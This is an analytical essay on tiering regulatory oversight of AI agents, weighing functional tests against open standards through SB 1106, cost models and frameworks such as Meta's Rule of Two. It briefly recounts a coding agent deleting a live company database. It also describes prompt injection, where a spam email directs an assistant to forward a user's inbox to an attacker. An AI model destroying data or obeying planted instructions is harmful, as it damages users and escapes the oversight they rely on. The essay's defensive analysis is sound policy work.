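# Functional Tests or Open Standards for Tiering the Oversight of AI Agents

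## AI agents, oversight tiers, and the choice between rules and standards

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through tools, with limited human direction. Because agents differ widely in their abilities and in how much harm they can cause, a regulator may want to sort them into oversight tiers, where the same supervisory duties apply to every agent in a tier. The regulator can assign agents to tiers using a functional test with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the agent can make purchases or run code. It can also use an open standard, under which someone judges the agent's risk as a whole. Lawyers and economists have debated this choice for half a century in other fields, including pilot licensing, pollution and tax. Most of their conclusions apply to agents, though some need adjustment.

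### Tools, permissions and duties

Most of today's agents have at their core a large language model, a program that can only produce text, which it does by predicting what comes next. Tools let the agent read from or act on things outside the model, such as a browser, a payment service or a database. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, in an agreed format, the software around the model carries out the request and feeds the result back, and the model produces its next step. This cycle repeats until the task is complete or the software stops it. An agent reordering printer paper might search a shop's website, compare prices, fill a basket and call a payment service, with no person involved after the first instruction.

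Permissions determine what an agent can do with each tool. A database account may allow reading only, or writing and deleting as well. A payment service may refuse any charge above a limit, and the software may hold certain requests until a person approves them. Programmers often let an agent run code only in an isolated test environment with no connection to anything of value. The same model can therefore power a harmless agent or a dangerous one, and a firm can turn the first into the second in an afternoon by changing a setting, without retraining the model. A classification based on an agent's abilities may be out of date the following week.

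The duties of a tier can be light or heavy. Registration, about the lightest, requires the provider to tell a public office that the agent exists, what it does and who answers for it. Heavier duties include testing before release, record-keeping and incident reports. The heaviest tiers may require a person to approve certain actions one by one, or an official to approve the agent before anyone uses it.

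The harm from a sorting mistake depends on these duties. A test is over-inclusive when it catches agents whose risk does not justify the tier's duties, and under-inclusive when it misses agents whose risk does. Over-inclusion takes an hour of a firm's time if the only duty is a registration form, but it may keep a harmless product off the market if the duty is six months of testing. A test that is too crude for a tier with heavy duties may therefore be good enough for one with light duties.

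### A speed limit and a duty to drive reasonably

Road traffic law uses both bright-line rules and open standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometers per hour is a bright-line rule, a legal test that lawmakers write in advance and people apply by checking stated facts, in this case with a speedometer or a radar gun. A duty to drive reasonably is an open standard, a legal test that states an aim or a list of factors and leaves its application to judgment in each case. Under this standard, a driver has to weigh the weather, the traffic and the children near the school gate, and guess how a court would later weigh them. A functional test for agents is a bright-line rule, like the speed limit, and depends on an observable ability of the agent.

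In *General Characteristics of Rules*, the legal economist Kaplow (1997) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a judge or official applies it. A water pollution rule might list the substances that nobody may release, whereas a standard would ban the release of "hazardous" substances and leave a tribunal to decide later which ones those are. Kaplow treats this difference as a matter of degree. A partial list makes a standard more like a rule, as does common knowledge of how the standard will be applied. If everyone expects the tribunal to follow a recent government study of dangerous substances, the vague ban works almost as if it contained the study's results. Similarly, a vague test of agent risk would work almost like a rule once a regulator had published thirty worked examples.

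Many tests fall between rules and standards. A law can give officials a list of factors to consider, or set a rule and allow exceptions. It can also use a rebuttable presumption, which classifies an agent automatically based on a stated fact but lets evidence overturn that classification. For example, a law might place every agent with a payment tool in the upper tier unless its provider proves that the agent can do little damage.

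### The argument from cost

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of law as an economic problem, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gave the argument its best-known form. A rule costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to study the subject and settle the answers beforehand, but it then costs less to apply. Under a standard, every firm has to work out what the words mean for its own case, and so does every official who reviews one.

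Writing a rule or standard is a one-time expense, but the expense of applying it recurs with each case, so rules do best where the same situation comes up often. Kaplow gives the example of dry cleaners and shops that handle automotive fluids. These businesses are small and numerous, and without a rule each would have to investigate what the chemicals do. A detailed rule for a substance that hardly anyone uses may never be applied. He adds that court records are a poor guide to how often a situation arises, because a clear rule may lead many people to comply without any dispute.

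The form of a law also affects conduct. People who can easily learn what the law requires are more likely to do it. Under a vague law, some firms give up harmless projects out of caution, and others pursue harmful ones because they wrongly believe a penalty is unlikely. So if ten thousand firms deploy much the same customer-service agent, a rule that settles the tier for all of them looks attractive, while an agent built for a single power station is a better candidate for individual judgment.

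One reply is that AI changes too fast for anyone to settle the answers beforehand. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) take this view of frontier AI (general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones) in *From Principles to Rules*. They warn that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, building up the regulator's expertise, and probably moving toward rules over time. Kaplow's answer to such arguments is that a legislature or agency can revise a rule. Tax and environmental authorities do so regularly, and firms have usable guidance in the meantime. A standard whose meaning changes with events is also hard to predict.

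The advice is also harder to apply to tiers, because Schuett and colleagues are mainly concerned with what safety duties should say, while a tiering test determines who has those duties. A firm that knows it is covered can ask the regulator what "safe and secure" means, but one that cannot tell whether it is covered may never get in touch. One of their stated assumptions is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and they accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions fail. This assumption is plausible for a large laboratory, but much less so for a dental practice that connects an agent to its booking system.

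The other reply comes from Kaplow himself, who confines his analysis mainly to laws that judge past conduct. Where an official rules on future conduct, as with a license, the applicant gets an answer before acting under either a rule or a standard, so a rule loses much of the advantage of giving guidance in advance. An agent tier can work either way. If an official assigns the tier before launch, a standard loses one of its main drawbacks, although the official still has to answer similar questions repeatedly. If firms classify themselves and the regulator checks later, the case for a rule is as strong as before. Kaplow finds that self-reporting tends to be efficient where firms can learn the facts far more cheaply than the government can, which is surely true of an agent's tools and permissions. He also notes that as the categories become finer, some firms will spend money on learning how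 best to report rather than on behaving better.

### Transparency, accessibility and congruence

In his 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Boston University law professor Diver divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that the relevant community accepts, accessible if people can apply it to concrete situations without excessive difficulty or effort, and congruent if it produces the behavior the policymaker wanted.

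His example is the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants a pilot to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents that the pilot might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver compares three ways of writing this down:

- No one may fly a commercial airplane after a sixtieth birthday. This was in substance the American rule at the time. Everyone understands it, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and leaves some in the air who should stop.
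- No one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. This version seems faithful to the aim, and different readers will apply it very differently.
- No one may fly who falls within a set of tables that combine age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The tables are objective and may separate high risks from low ones quite well, at the price of being laborious to use.

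Repairing one version tends to bring back the faults of another. Suppose the age rule gains an exception for fit pilots over sixty. An exception for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, while one for anyone who can lift a certain weight and run five miles in forty minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to the "unreasonable risk" version helps less than one might expect, because readers still do not know what each factor means or how much it counts. AI laws that follow a vague test with a list of considerations have the same problem.

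Officials usually prefer precision. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, has taken that as its general position, and it once urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to state its registration standards as rules as far as feasible. Diver, who prepared a report for the Conference and drew on it for the article, does not think precision is always worth having, and he doubts that anyone can judge it from the wording alone. If everybody in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than sixty", the first two versions would be equally transparent. He suggests testing a rule by asking a sample of its audience to apply it to hypothetical cases. How often they agree with each other indicates transparency, how often they agree with the rulemaker's intended answers indicates congruence, and how long they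 take indicates accessibility. He regards these measures as expensive and imperfect proxies, but a regulator could still try the experiment on a draft test for agents before enacting it.

Even exact or detailed rules can be applied inconsistently. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) recounts a study by Lisa Shay and colleagues (2013) in which fifty-two programmers independently wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. On the same real-world driving data, their programs issued markedly different numbers and types of citations. A speed limit is an exact number, but it does not settle whether a driver who exceeds it, slows for a bend and exceeds it again has committed one offense or two. Inspectors of nursing homes have also applied detailed rules inconsistently. The test "Can the agent run code?" looks at least as simple as a speed limit, but it leaves at least as much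 open, since even a spreadsheet formula is code of a sort.

Transparency and accessibility together roughly match what administrators call administrability, which is how cheaply, quickly and consistently firms and officials can apply a test. The cost to firms is the part most likely to be overlooked. Kaplow credits Diver with observing that regulators may care more about their own expenses than about those of the people they regulate. A regulator with a small staff may prefer a vague test that firms must interpret at their own expense, and one with many cases to decide may prefer a crude test that takes a minute per case.

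### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

The philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), explained why better drafting cannot entirely stop rules from covering harmless cases and missing harmful ones. Every rule rests on a generalization. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to disturb the diners, but the ban also keeps out quiet dogs and doesn't apply to shouting guests. The rule has to bind even where the generalization is false, since otherwise people would simply be applying its purpose and there would be no rule. Cass Sunstein, in *Problems with Rules* (1995), added that a rule that fits well at first comes to fit badly as circumstances change.

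This objection is serious for agents. The harm an agent can do depends on what its tools are connected to, whether anyone can undo its actions, and who relies on its output, and a test of one ability does not measure these factors.

Defenders of rules reply that standards produce errors too, and that critics often compare a real rule with an ideal standard. Kaplow points out that the usual picture of standards, in which the decision-maker considers every relevant fact, assumes almost unlimited time and money. In an ordinary negligence case with modest sums at stake, nobody commissions many expert studies. Tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked to set an appropriate tax. Schauer himself defended rules on similar grounds. People allowed to look past a rule to its purpose will sometimes get the purpose wrong, and a lawmaker may reasonably prefer the rule's errors to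 theirs.

If an official has twenty minutes to judge an agent's overall risk from a file that its provider wrote, the official may well check only whether the agent can spend money or run code. The standard has then become a functional test, but one that is unpublished and may differ between officials.

### Avoidance

Precise rules also let people see exactly how to escape them. Kaplow concedes that, for tax evasion, more detail in advance can help the people the law is trying to catch, and that some uncertainty may be useful because they cannot predict the outcome. Sunstein made the same complaint about rules in general, arguing that clear boundaries let people cause the same harm by doing something technically exempt. For instance, companies have arranged leases to fall just outside an accounting threshold.

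Not every change a firm makes to avoid a tier is gaming, which means changing a system's design, description or paperwork to land in a lighter tier without lowering its risk. Suppose a functional test covers agents that can make purchases. One firm removes the payment tool, so customers have to read the order and pay for it themselves. This makes the agent safer, so the test has done some good. A second firm also removes the payment tool but adds a small program that pays for whatever the agent leaves in the basket. The two agents look alike on paper. A regulator can make the test harder to get around by basing it on the effect, as in "its output leads to a payment without human approval", but this also makes it harder to check.

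Vagueness meant to deter evasion also affects honest firms. Kaplow reports, from work on negligence law, that people who are uncertain where liability begins may take too much care, since a little more effort could spare them a large penalty, although very great uncertainty may lead them to take too little. Adding detail to the rules can sometimes cost less, because if the detail closes off the profitable tricks, firms stop paying advisers to devise them.

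Providers can also game a standard, though they tend to do so in how they describe the agent rather than in how they design it. A provider knows its agent better than the regulator does, and under a standard its own description is likely to be the main evidence. It can write a risk assessment that covers the safeguards at length and says little about the cases in which they fail. Gaming a functional test tends to happen in the design, where an inspector with access to the system has some chance of finding it.

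### A cost model

A simple formula brings most of these arguments together. Let F be the cost of making the test, n the number of agents it has to sort, a the cost of applying it to one agent, and e the expected cost of misclassifying that agent. With R for the rule and S for the standard, the totals are:

Rule: F_R + n(a_R + e_R)

Standard: F_S + n(a_S + e_S)

The first two arguments concern F and a. Rules have a high F and a low a, and standards have the reverse. Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and gaming are all counted in e. The cost of application should include spending by both firms and officials.

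In a hypothetical example, the rule costs $2,000,000 to make and $100 to apply to each agent, while the standard costs $200,000 to make and $2,100 to apply to each agent. The rule therefore costs $1,800,000 more to make but saves $2,000 per agent. If neither test ever produces an error, the rule is cheaper overall above 900 agents.

Errors add to these costs. In this example, needless duties cost a firm 20,000 per agent, and each missed agent causes 200,000 of harm that the duties would have prevented. The rule wrongly catches 5 percent of agents and misses 1 percent, so its error cost per agent, e_R, is 1,000 plus 2,000, or 3,000. The standard wrongly catches 2 percent and misses 0.25 percent, so its error cost per agent, e_S, is 400 plus 500, or 900. With these included, each agent costs 3,100 under the rule and 3,000 under the standard. Since the standard also costs less to make, it is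 cheaper than the rule for any number of agents.

| Number of agents | Rule, no errors | Standard, no errors | Rule, with errors | Standard, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,050,000 | 1,250,000 | 3,550,000 | 1,700,000 |
| 900 | 2,090,000 | 2,090,000 | 4,790,000 | 2,900,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,500,000 | 10,700,000 | 17,500,000 | 15,200,000 |

The result is sensitive to small changes. If better drafting lowers e_R from 3,000 to 2,500, the rule saves 400 per agent and is cheaper above 4,500 agents. If changes in the technology require a complete rewrite of the rule at the original price, the break-even point in the error-free case rises from 900 to 1,900 agents. If gaming gets one more agent in a hundred below the line, e_R rises by 2,000.

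A regulator could estimate F and a from budgets and time sheets. The error terms are much harder to estimate because they depend on harms that may not have happened yet. They are also averages, so a single missed agent that can do enormous damage can outweigh thousands of correct decisions. It is also unclear what n should count. Kaplow's argument about frequency concerns situations that resemble each other, and five thousand agents that have little in common beyond a language model may be no easier to write rules for than five thousand separate problems.

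### Five sample agents

In this example, a heavy oversight tier requires testing before release and human approval of important actions. The single functional test for entry is whether an agent can buy things or run code. The table applies this test to five invented agents. Agent C helps hospital staff with triage, which means deciding which patients to treat first.

| Agent | Can it buy things or run code? | Result |
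|---|---|---|
| A: shopping agent with a $50 limit | Yes | Caught; over-inclusion |
| B: coding agent confined to an isolated test environment | Yes | Caught; over-inclusion, as long as the isolation holds |
| C: read-only agent that advises on emergency patient triage | No | Missed; under-inclusion |
| D: research agent that can browse and submit web forms | Unclear | Depends on the reading of "buy" and "run" |
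| E: coding agent with write access to a live database | Yes | Caught; correct |

Agents A and B have the abilities that the test names, but their permissions keep the likely damage small. The test gives the same result for B and E for the same reason, even though a mistake by E may destroy a company's records, while B can only spoil a test machine. Agent C can only read patients' details and display a recommendation, but a tired nurse may follow a bad one. A test of the agent's own actions cannot detect harm that results from the nurse's actions.

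Agent D's provider could truthfully say that it has no tool for making payments or running code. But D can fill in web forms through its browser, and online orders, job applications and complaints to the police can all be made that way. Some websites will also run any code that a visitor types into a box. Whether D can buy things may depend on whether its browser has a stored payment card, which is a feature of one user's settings rather than of the product.

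If fifty reviewers took Diver's experiment with these five descriptions, they would probably agree about A, B, C and E within about a minute and disagree about D. By his measures, the test would do well on transparency and accessibility but badly on congruence, because it gives a clearly right answer only for E.

A drafter can improve it by adding exemptions. One for agents with low spending limits would release A, and one for agents in isolated environments would release B. But each exemption needs a boundary. A firm could divide a large purchase among twenty agents that each stay under the spending limit, and someone would have to define how isolated an environment must be when a programmer can easily copy the agent's output into a live system. Neither exemption would catch C. For that, the drafter would have to ask about the setting in which the agent is used, which could also catch agents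 that hospitals use to book meeting rooms.

Under an open standard such as "agents that could cause serious harm, considering their access, their setting and whether their actions can be undone", reviewers would very likely put C and E in the tier and leave A out. They might differ over B, depending on how much they trusted the isolation. They would still disagree about D, and each would need much longer than a minute.

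## California's SB 1106: defining agents by what they can do

In June 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon rewrote his bill SB 1106 to define "agentic artificial intelligence" by a set of abilities. The list included making purchases and running code, as did the test for the five sample agents. Three weeks later the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, replaced this definition with a looser one that Cabaldon had supplied. The bill did not become law. Its two drafts are still worth comparing because they left different amounts to judgment, despite having the same author and much the same purpose.

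SB 1106 began as a bill about data brokers, companies that collect and profit from the data of people they have no direct relationship with. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed it as such in April in *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026). The Senate passed that version 39–0, so the vote is no evidence that senators agreed on what an agent is.

### Three abilities at once

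The June text covered "stochastic" artificial intelligence, meaning AI whose output depends partly on chance, if it had all three of these abilities:

- **Pursuing an objective that is abstract or takes several steps.** The system had to split the objective into tasks as it went along, or hand tasks to other systems. Asked to plan a family trip, for example, it would work out for itself that it needed dates, trains and a hotel. It might also change its approach because of results, without new instructions or consent.
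- **Acting.** The text listed controlling or carrying out actions or tasks, running code externally, using external tools, making purchases, and getting into accounts or applications that need a login. Any one of these was enough.
- **"Egressing" the network or shell of the system or its user.** Network egress means sending data out of a private network, for instance from an office's computers to the internet. A shell is a program that takes typed commands and passes them to the operating system. "Egressing" a shell is not a standard expression, but it presumably means reaching things beyond the command environment in which the system runs.

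Almost every agent carries out tasks and so had the second ability. Purchases and code were the most concrete items in the definition, but they had little effect on which systems it covered. That depended mostly on the third ability.

The text also excluded any system that could respond only to its user's direct prompts and instructions and had neither network egress nor shell access. A chatbot that answers questions only from what it learned in training is one example. The exclusion was mostly a precaution, since a system without either kind of access already failed the third condition.

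A system could have the three abilities "alone or in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence". Cabaldon probably wanted to stop firms from dividing the abilities among several systems, but the clause is circular. If one system plans and another makes the outside connection, neither has all three abilities alone, and each counts as agentic AI only if the other already does. A firm could also have an ordinary relay program, which is not AI, make the outside connection and say that the agent never connects outside its network.

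### Objections to the June text

Nobody registered opposition to the bill. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, said it would support the bill if the definition changed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the group's three objections and added its own in *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis for its July 1 hearing.

CAIDP objected first to the word "stochastic", which describes today's large language models but not all agents, and some of the exceptions are already on the market. Developers are also exploring hybrids of language models and older kinds of autonomous software. An agent with no randomness could be just as dangerous but would fall outside the definition, and an enforcement agency would have to establish how stochastic a system was before any duty applied. Developers could also game the definition, because a language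 model normally picks each word partly at random, and one setting can turn off most of this randomness without making the agent safer.

The second objection was to the requirement that an agent have all three abilities. An agent that could carry out tasks by itself and use outside services would not count unless it could also leave its network. CAIDP said that experts and developers describe agentic systems as showing one or more hallmarks of agency, to varying degrees. The requirement also makes the definition easier to avoid, because a provider needs to remove only one ability, or appear to, and can choose the easiest one.

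CAIDP's last complaint was that some details of the definition, particularly network egress, purchases and logins, would miss existing agents or go out of date. The objection is strong for network egress, which every covered system had to have. It is weaker for purchases and logins, which were only two ways of meeting the second condition. An agent that paid or identified itself by some future method would still meet that condition by carrying out a task.

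CAIDP's proposed definition joined three conditions with "or", but applied only to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents". Read literally, it would have replaced one kind of under-inclusion with another, because it leaves out any agent that works alone, however much damage that agent can do. The wording is close to a distinction in a February 2026 paper by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, which uses "AI agents" for individual systems and "agentic AI" for groups of them working together.

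The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted a simple, broad definition and found the June text neither. It wanted simplicity so that businesses and courts would not have to answer highly technical questions about a system's design to find out whether a law covers it, and breadth because other laws will borrow the term. California's definition of "artificial intelligence" took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 code sections eighteen months later. The committee thought legislators could narrow a broad term for a particular law more easily than they could widen a narrow one. It also warned that technical details become obsolete, and concluded that a definition lasts longer if it depends on a system's behavior rather than its inner workings.

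This last principle supports functional tests. It counts against "stochastic", which concerns how a system works, and largely against network egress, but not against asking about purchases. Simple wording can still be hard to apply. The committee offered a sample definition covering systems of "one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions and take actions to achieve "complex objectives". It is short, contains no jargon and avoids CAIDP's problem with single agents. But a firm whose agent reorders printer paper would have to guess whether that is a complex objective. In Diver's terms, the sample may do poorly on both transparency and accessibility.

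### From conditions to examples

The committee adopted Cabaldon's replacement instead of its own sample. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, shows the July 2 amendment next to the deleted June wording. The amendment removed the word "stochastic" and the list of three required abilities. A system now counts if it can pursue multistep or abstract goals in a certain independent way and can "act in the world", including running code, using external tools, making purchases, accessing accounts that need a login, and "operating outside its own". The sentence ends there, apparently missing a noun such as "network".

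In a statute, "including" normally introduces examples and leaves the list open. Network egress, once required of every covered system, therefore became one of several ways of acting in the world. An agent that does something unlisted, such as steering a warehouse robot, can still count if someone judges that it acts in the world. As Kaplow observed, a partial list makes a standard more like a rule. Providers whose agents do something on the list can be fairly confident that their agents meet this test, while other providers have to interpret the general phrase.

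The amendment moved the test only partway toward an open standard. An official applying the July text would need judgment to decide what an agent can do, but would not consider how much harm it could cause. Two agents with the same abilities would get the same result even if one ran a toy shop and the other a water utility.

The July text is narrower than the June text in one respect. Under the June text, an agent's pursuit of an objective "may include" changing its behavior without the user's consent. The July text appears to require this ability, since the system must be able to adjust its behavior based on results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". A provider could game this test by adding a confirmation button that users click without reading before each step, then saying that its agent always waits. An agent whose users can turn the button off would still count, because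 the definition depends on what the system can do.

The exclusion also became less clear. In June it covered a prompt-only system that "does not have" network egress or shell access, which most readers would take to mean it has neither. The July wording is "lacks network egress or shell access", so a provider could argue that lacking one of the two is enough.

### The five sample agents under both texts

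The comparison below assumes that all five agents are stochastic and independent enough to meet the conditions about pursuing goals.

| Agent | June text | July text |
|---|---|---|
| A: shopping agent with a $50 limit | In | In |
| B: coding agent confined to an isolated test environment | Out | Very likely in |
| C: read-only agent that advises on emergency patient triage | Out if it stays inside the hospital's network | Unclear |
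| D: research agent that can browse and submit web forms | In | In |
| E: coding agent with write access to a live database | Depends on where the database is | In |

A and D are still covered because both use public websites. D was the doubtful case when the only question was whether an agent could buy things or run code. Under either text of SB 1106, browsing the web and submitting forms is enough to be covered, so nobody has to decide whether a particular form amounts to a purchase.

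B was outside the June definition but falls within the July one. The isolation that keeps B from doing harm also keeps it from leaving its network, so the June text excluded it without a special exemption. The July text lists running code as an example of acting in the world. B's provider could reply that code in a sealed environment does not affect the world, but that would be hard to argue against a listed example.

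The most important change is that the July text covers E wherever its database is. Companies often keep their most valuable records inside their own networks, so a coding agent on the same network could destroy a live database without going outside. Under the June text, E's provider could argue that E was not agentic AI, even though the committee's own example of harm was the deletion of a live company database by a similar agent on the coding platform Replit. Whether an agent can leave its network is a rough measure of its reach, and it fails when the data that needs protecting is already inside.

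C remains difficult to classify. If it runs on the hospital's own computers, the June text leaves it out. If its provider runs the model elsewhere, patients' details must cross a network boundary, and lawyers could argue over whether the agent has "egressed" anything. Under the July text, C uses an external tool to read records, but showing a nurse a recommendation is hardly acting in the world. If it responds only when a nurse asks, the exclusion may also apply. Neither text accounts for the staff's reliance on C's advice.

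### An inventory and a risk analysis, without tiers

SB 1106 attached few consequences to its definition of agents. Including B would not be worthwhile if the definition led to months of testing, but the bill set no tiers and gave private providers no new duties. It added the definition to an existing law on training data for generative AI without changing what that law requires. The term had practical consequences only for the state, as the versions of the bill collected on CalMatters' *SB 1106* (2026) show.

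One was an inventory. California's Department of Technology already had to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, or propose to, and the July text added agentic AI to that list. For each agent, the department would describe the decisions it can make or support, the intended benefits, the alternatives, any research on how well it works, and the measures in place against risks such as security failures.

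The other was a small addition to a risk analysis by the Office of Emergency Services. The office examines, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The bill would have required any recommendations in that analysis about changes in AI technology to include agentic AI.

The inventory would have combined two quite different tests. Existing law treats an automated decision system as "high-risk" if it assists or replaces human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions about access to housing, credit or health care. This test depends on a decision's effect on people and is much closer to an open standard than the ability test. If a state-run hospital used Agent C for triage, the department would probably have to list it as high-risk even if it did not count as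 agentic AI. The ability test would bring in Agent E, and any overlap between the two tests does little harm in a register.

Since the duties were light and fell on state bodies, firms had little reason to game the definition, so the bill's history is evidence about how to draft a definition but not about whether firms would try to avoid it. Cabaldon warned the committee that, without distinctions among kinds of AI, the legislature could over-regulate or under-regulate tools with widely different capabilities. But his definition only separates agents from other AI and doesn't distinguish among agents, so a later law with heavy duties would have needed another test to decide which agents they should cover.

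The privacy committee approved the amended bill 12–0 on July 1. On August 5 the Assembly Appropriations Committee placed it on its suspense file, where costly bills wait for a decision as a group. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists SB 1106 as "Hold in committee", with no reason. At the same hearing the committee held a bill on AI in critical infrastructure but passed one on automated decision systems, so it was not blocking every AI bill. The deadline for passing bills in the two-year session was August 31, and SB 1106 died without a vote of the full Assembly. Reviving its definition will require a new bill. CalMatters still labels SB 1106 "In Progress" but records no action after August 13.

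### A federal draft based on the user's authorization

A June 2026 draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, proposed a trigger that does not depend on an agent's abilities. The draft covers a software agent that is "expressly authorized by a user" to act for them on a large online platform, defined as one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents used the special interfaces that platforms would have to offer. Agent A would be covered once a shopper authorized it to buy from a large platform, whereas E, which works inside one company's systems, would not, even though it is more dangerous. An authorization is easier to check than independence or network egress because it should leave a record. Registration would also bring access to the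 platform on the same terms as the user, so many providers would want to be covered. Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on July 21. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser and visit a platform as if they were the user. For covered agents, the draft relies heavily on open standards, including a duty to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

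## Published classification schemes: tool lists, permission combinations and autonomy levels

SB 1106 separated agents from other AI but offered no way to classify the agents. Public agencies, companies and researchers have published several schemes for classifying them. Most are for organizations that manage their own agents, so a regulator that adopted one would also have to decide who answers the scheme's questions and who checks the answers.

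### A register of abilities, risks and controls

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first published its *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* in July 2025. The country's national guidance on agents refers readers to the framework for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gave a longer account that December. It lists thirteen abilities, including planning, delegating to other agents, business transactions, official communication, controlling a computer by mouse and keyboard, running code, and managing files and data.

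They list abilities instead of tools because dozens of search services do much the same thing, while a single connection to the code-sharing site GitHub can let an agent both read and change code. A list of tools would soon be out of date. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer declares on a form which of the thirteen abilities the agent has.
2. The developer looks up the agent's risks in a register. Some apply to every agent, because they come from the model, its instructions or the system's design. Others apply only to agents with a particular ability.
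3. The developer rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood.
4. Risks that fall below the organization's own minimum for either rating drop out.
5. The developer adopts the controls that the register recommends for the remaining risks. Some are compulsory, some allow adaptation, and some are only for high-risk systems.
6. The organization decides whether it can accept the risk that is left, and a central team audits the forms.

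For business transactions, the register lists the risks of unauthorized purchases and leaked payment credentials. Its controls include asking the user to confirm each transaction and limiting the agent to proposing transactions, which a separate program carries out. For running code, one control is an isolated environment with no network access by default. Agent B's isolation needed an exemption under the simple test of buying things or running code, but it is an ordinary control in the register.

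Khoo and colleagues work through two invented agents. One researches topics on the web, where malicious websites might plant instructions for it. They rate this risk 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, above the imagined company's minimums of 3 and 4. Applying these minimums leaves ten risks, with 17 controls. The other agent writes and deploys simple web apps. It has 25 remaining risks, partly because it has more abilities and partly because its more cautious imagined company sets a lower minimum.

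The declaration is therefore close to a functional test, while the ratings are an open standard. An inspector can compare the declared abilities with the agent's tools and permissions, but the impact rating depends on the field of use, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. Two firms with identical agents may also have different duties because they tolerate different amounts of risk. That makes sense inside a company, but under a law firms would have an incentive to claim a high tolerance for risk to reduce their duties, so the regulator would have to set the minimums itself.

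Khoo and colleagues report no empirical evaluation yet. They count 48 applicable risks in their coding agent example, but the published register contains only 46. They also assume that systems with more abilities are inherently riskier, and they mention risks from combinations of abilities only briefly, as risks that may remain after the controls are in place.

### At most two properties out of three

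Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is about one such combination. It deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Meta considers this an unsolved weakness of all large language models. Until someone can reliably detect and block such attacks, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

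- It processes input that may be untrustworthy, such as web pages or strangers' emails.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

A session begins with an empty working memory. To apply the rule, a developer checks which of the three properties the agent has in a session. If it has all three, the developer removes or restricts one. If the task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check.

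In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a spam message with instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read the spam, see the private messages and send email. The developer can stop it by admitting messages only from trusted senders, denying the assistant access to real inboxes, or having a person check each draft to an unfamiliar address.

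A combination of abilities can track risk better than a single ability because this kind of harm takes several steps. An agent that reads hostile text but can't access private data has nothing private to leak, and one that can send email but reads only its owner's notes is hard for a stranger to hijack. Three yes-or-no properties make eight combinations. A test that covered agents with at least one property would cover seven of them, and so most harmless assistants, whereas the Rule of Two restricts only the combination of all three.

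A provider could also fall outside the June text of SB 1106 by dropping one of three abilities. Doing the same to avoid the Rule of Two's restrictions is mostly good, because removing any one of its three properties breaks the attacker's route. But the removal has to be real. A firm could run one session that reads the web and leaves notes for another that holds the passwords. Each session would have only two properties, but the notes could still carry an attacker's instructions between them.

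The rule's main weakness is its narrow aim. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that changes live systems inside a company with little human involvement. This agent satisfies the rule as long as it reads only trusted material, although it could delete a database without any attacker's help. The rule is therefore seriously under-inclusive for a regulator worried about accidents.

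An outsider can check an agent's permissions to see whether it can send messages or change records. Deciding which data is sensitive or which input is trustworthy takes more judgment. Meta suggests treating close friends as trusted senders, but a friend's account can be hacked. Meta reports no test of how many attacks the rule prevents or how consistently developers apply it.

### Levels set by the user's role

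*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by what the user does while the agent works. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's capabilities.

| Level | User's role | Control that the user must have | Example from June 2025 |
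|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and starts or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Can take over from the agent and hand work back | OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser |
| L3 | Consultant | Can give detailed feedback, not just approval | Google's Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and can set which ones need approval | Devin, a coding agent |
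| L5 | Observer | Has an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

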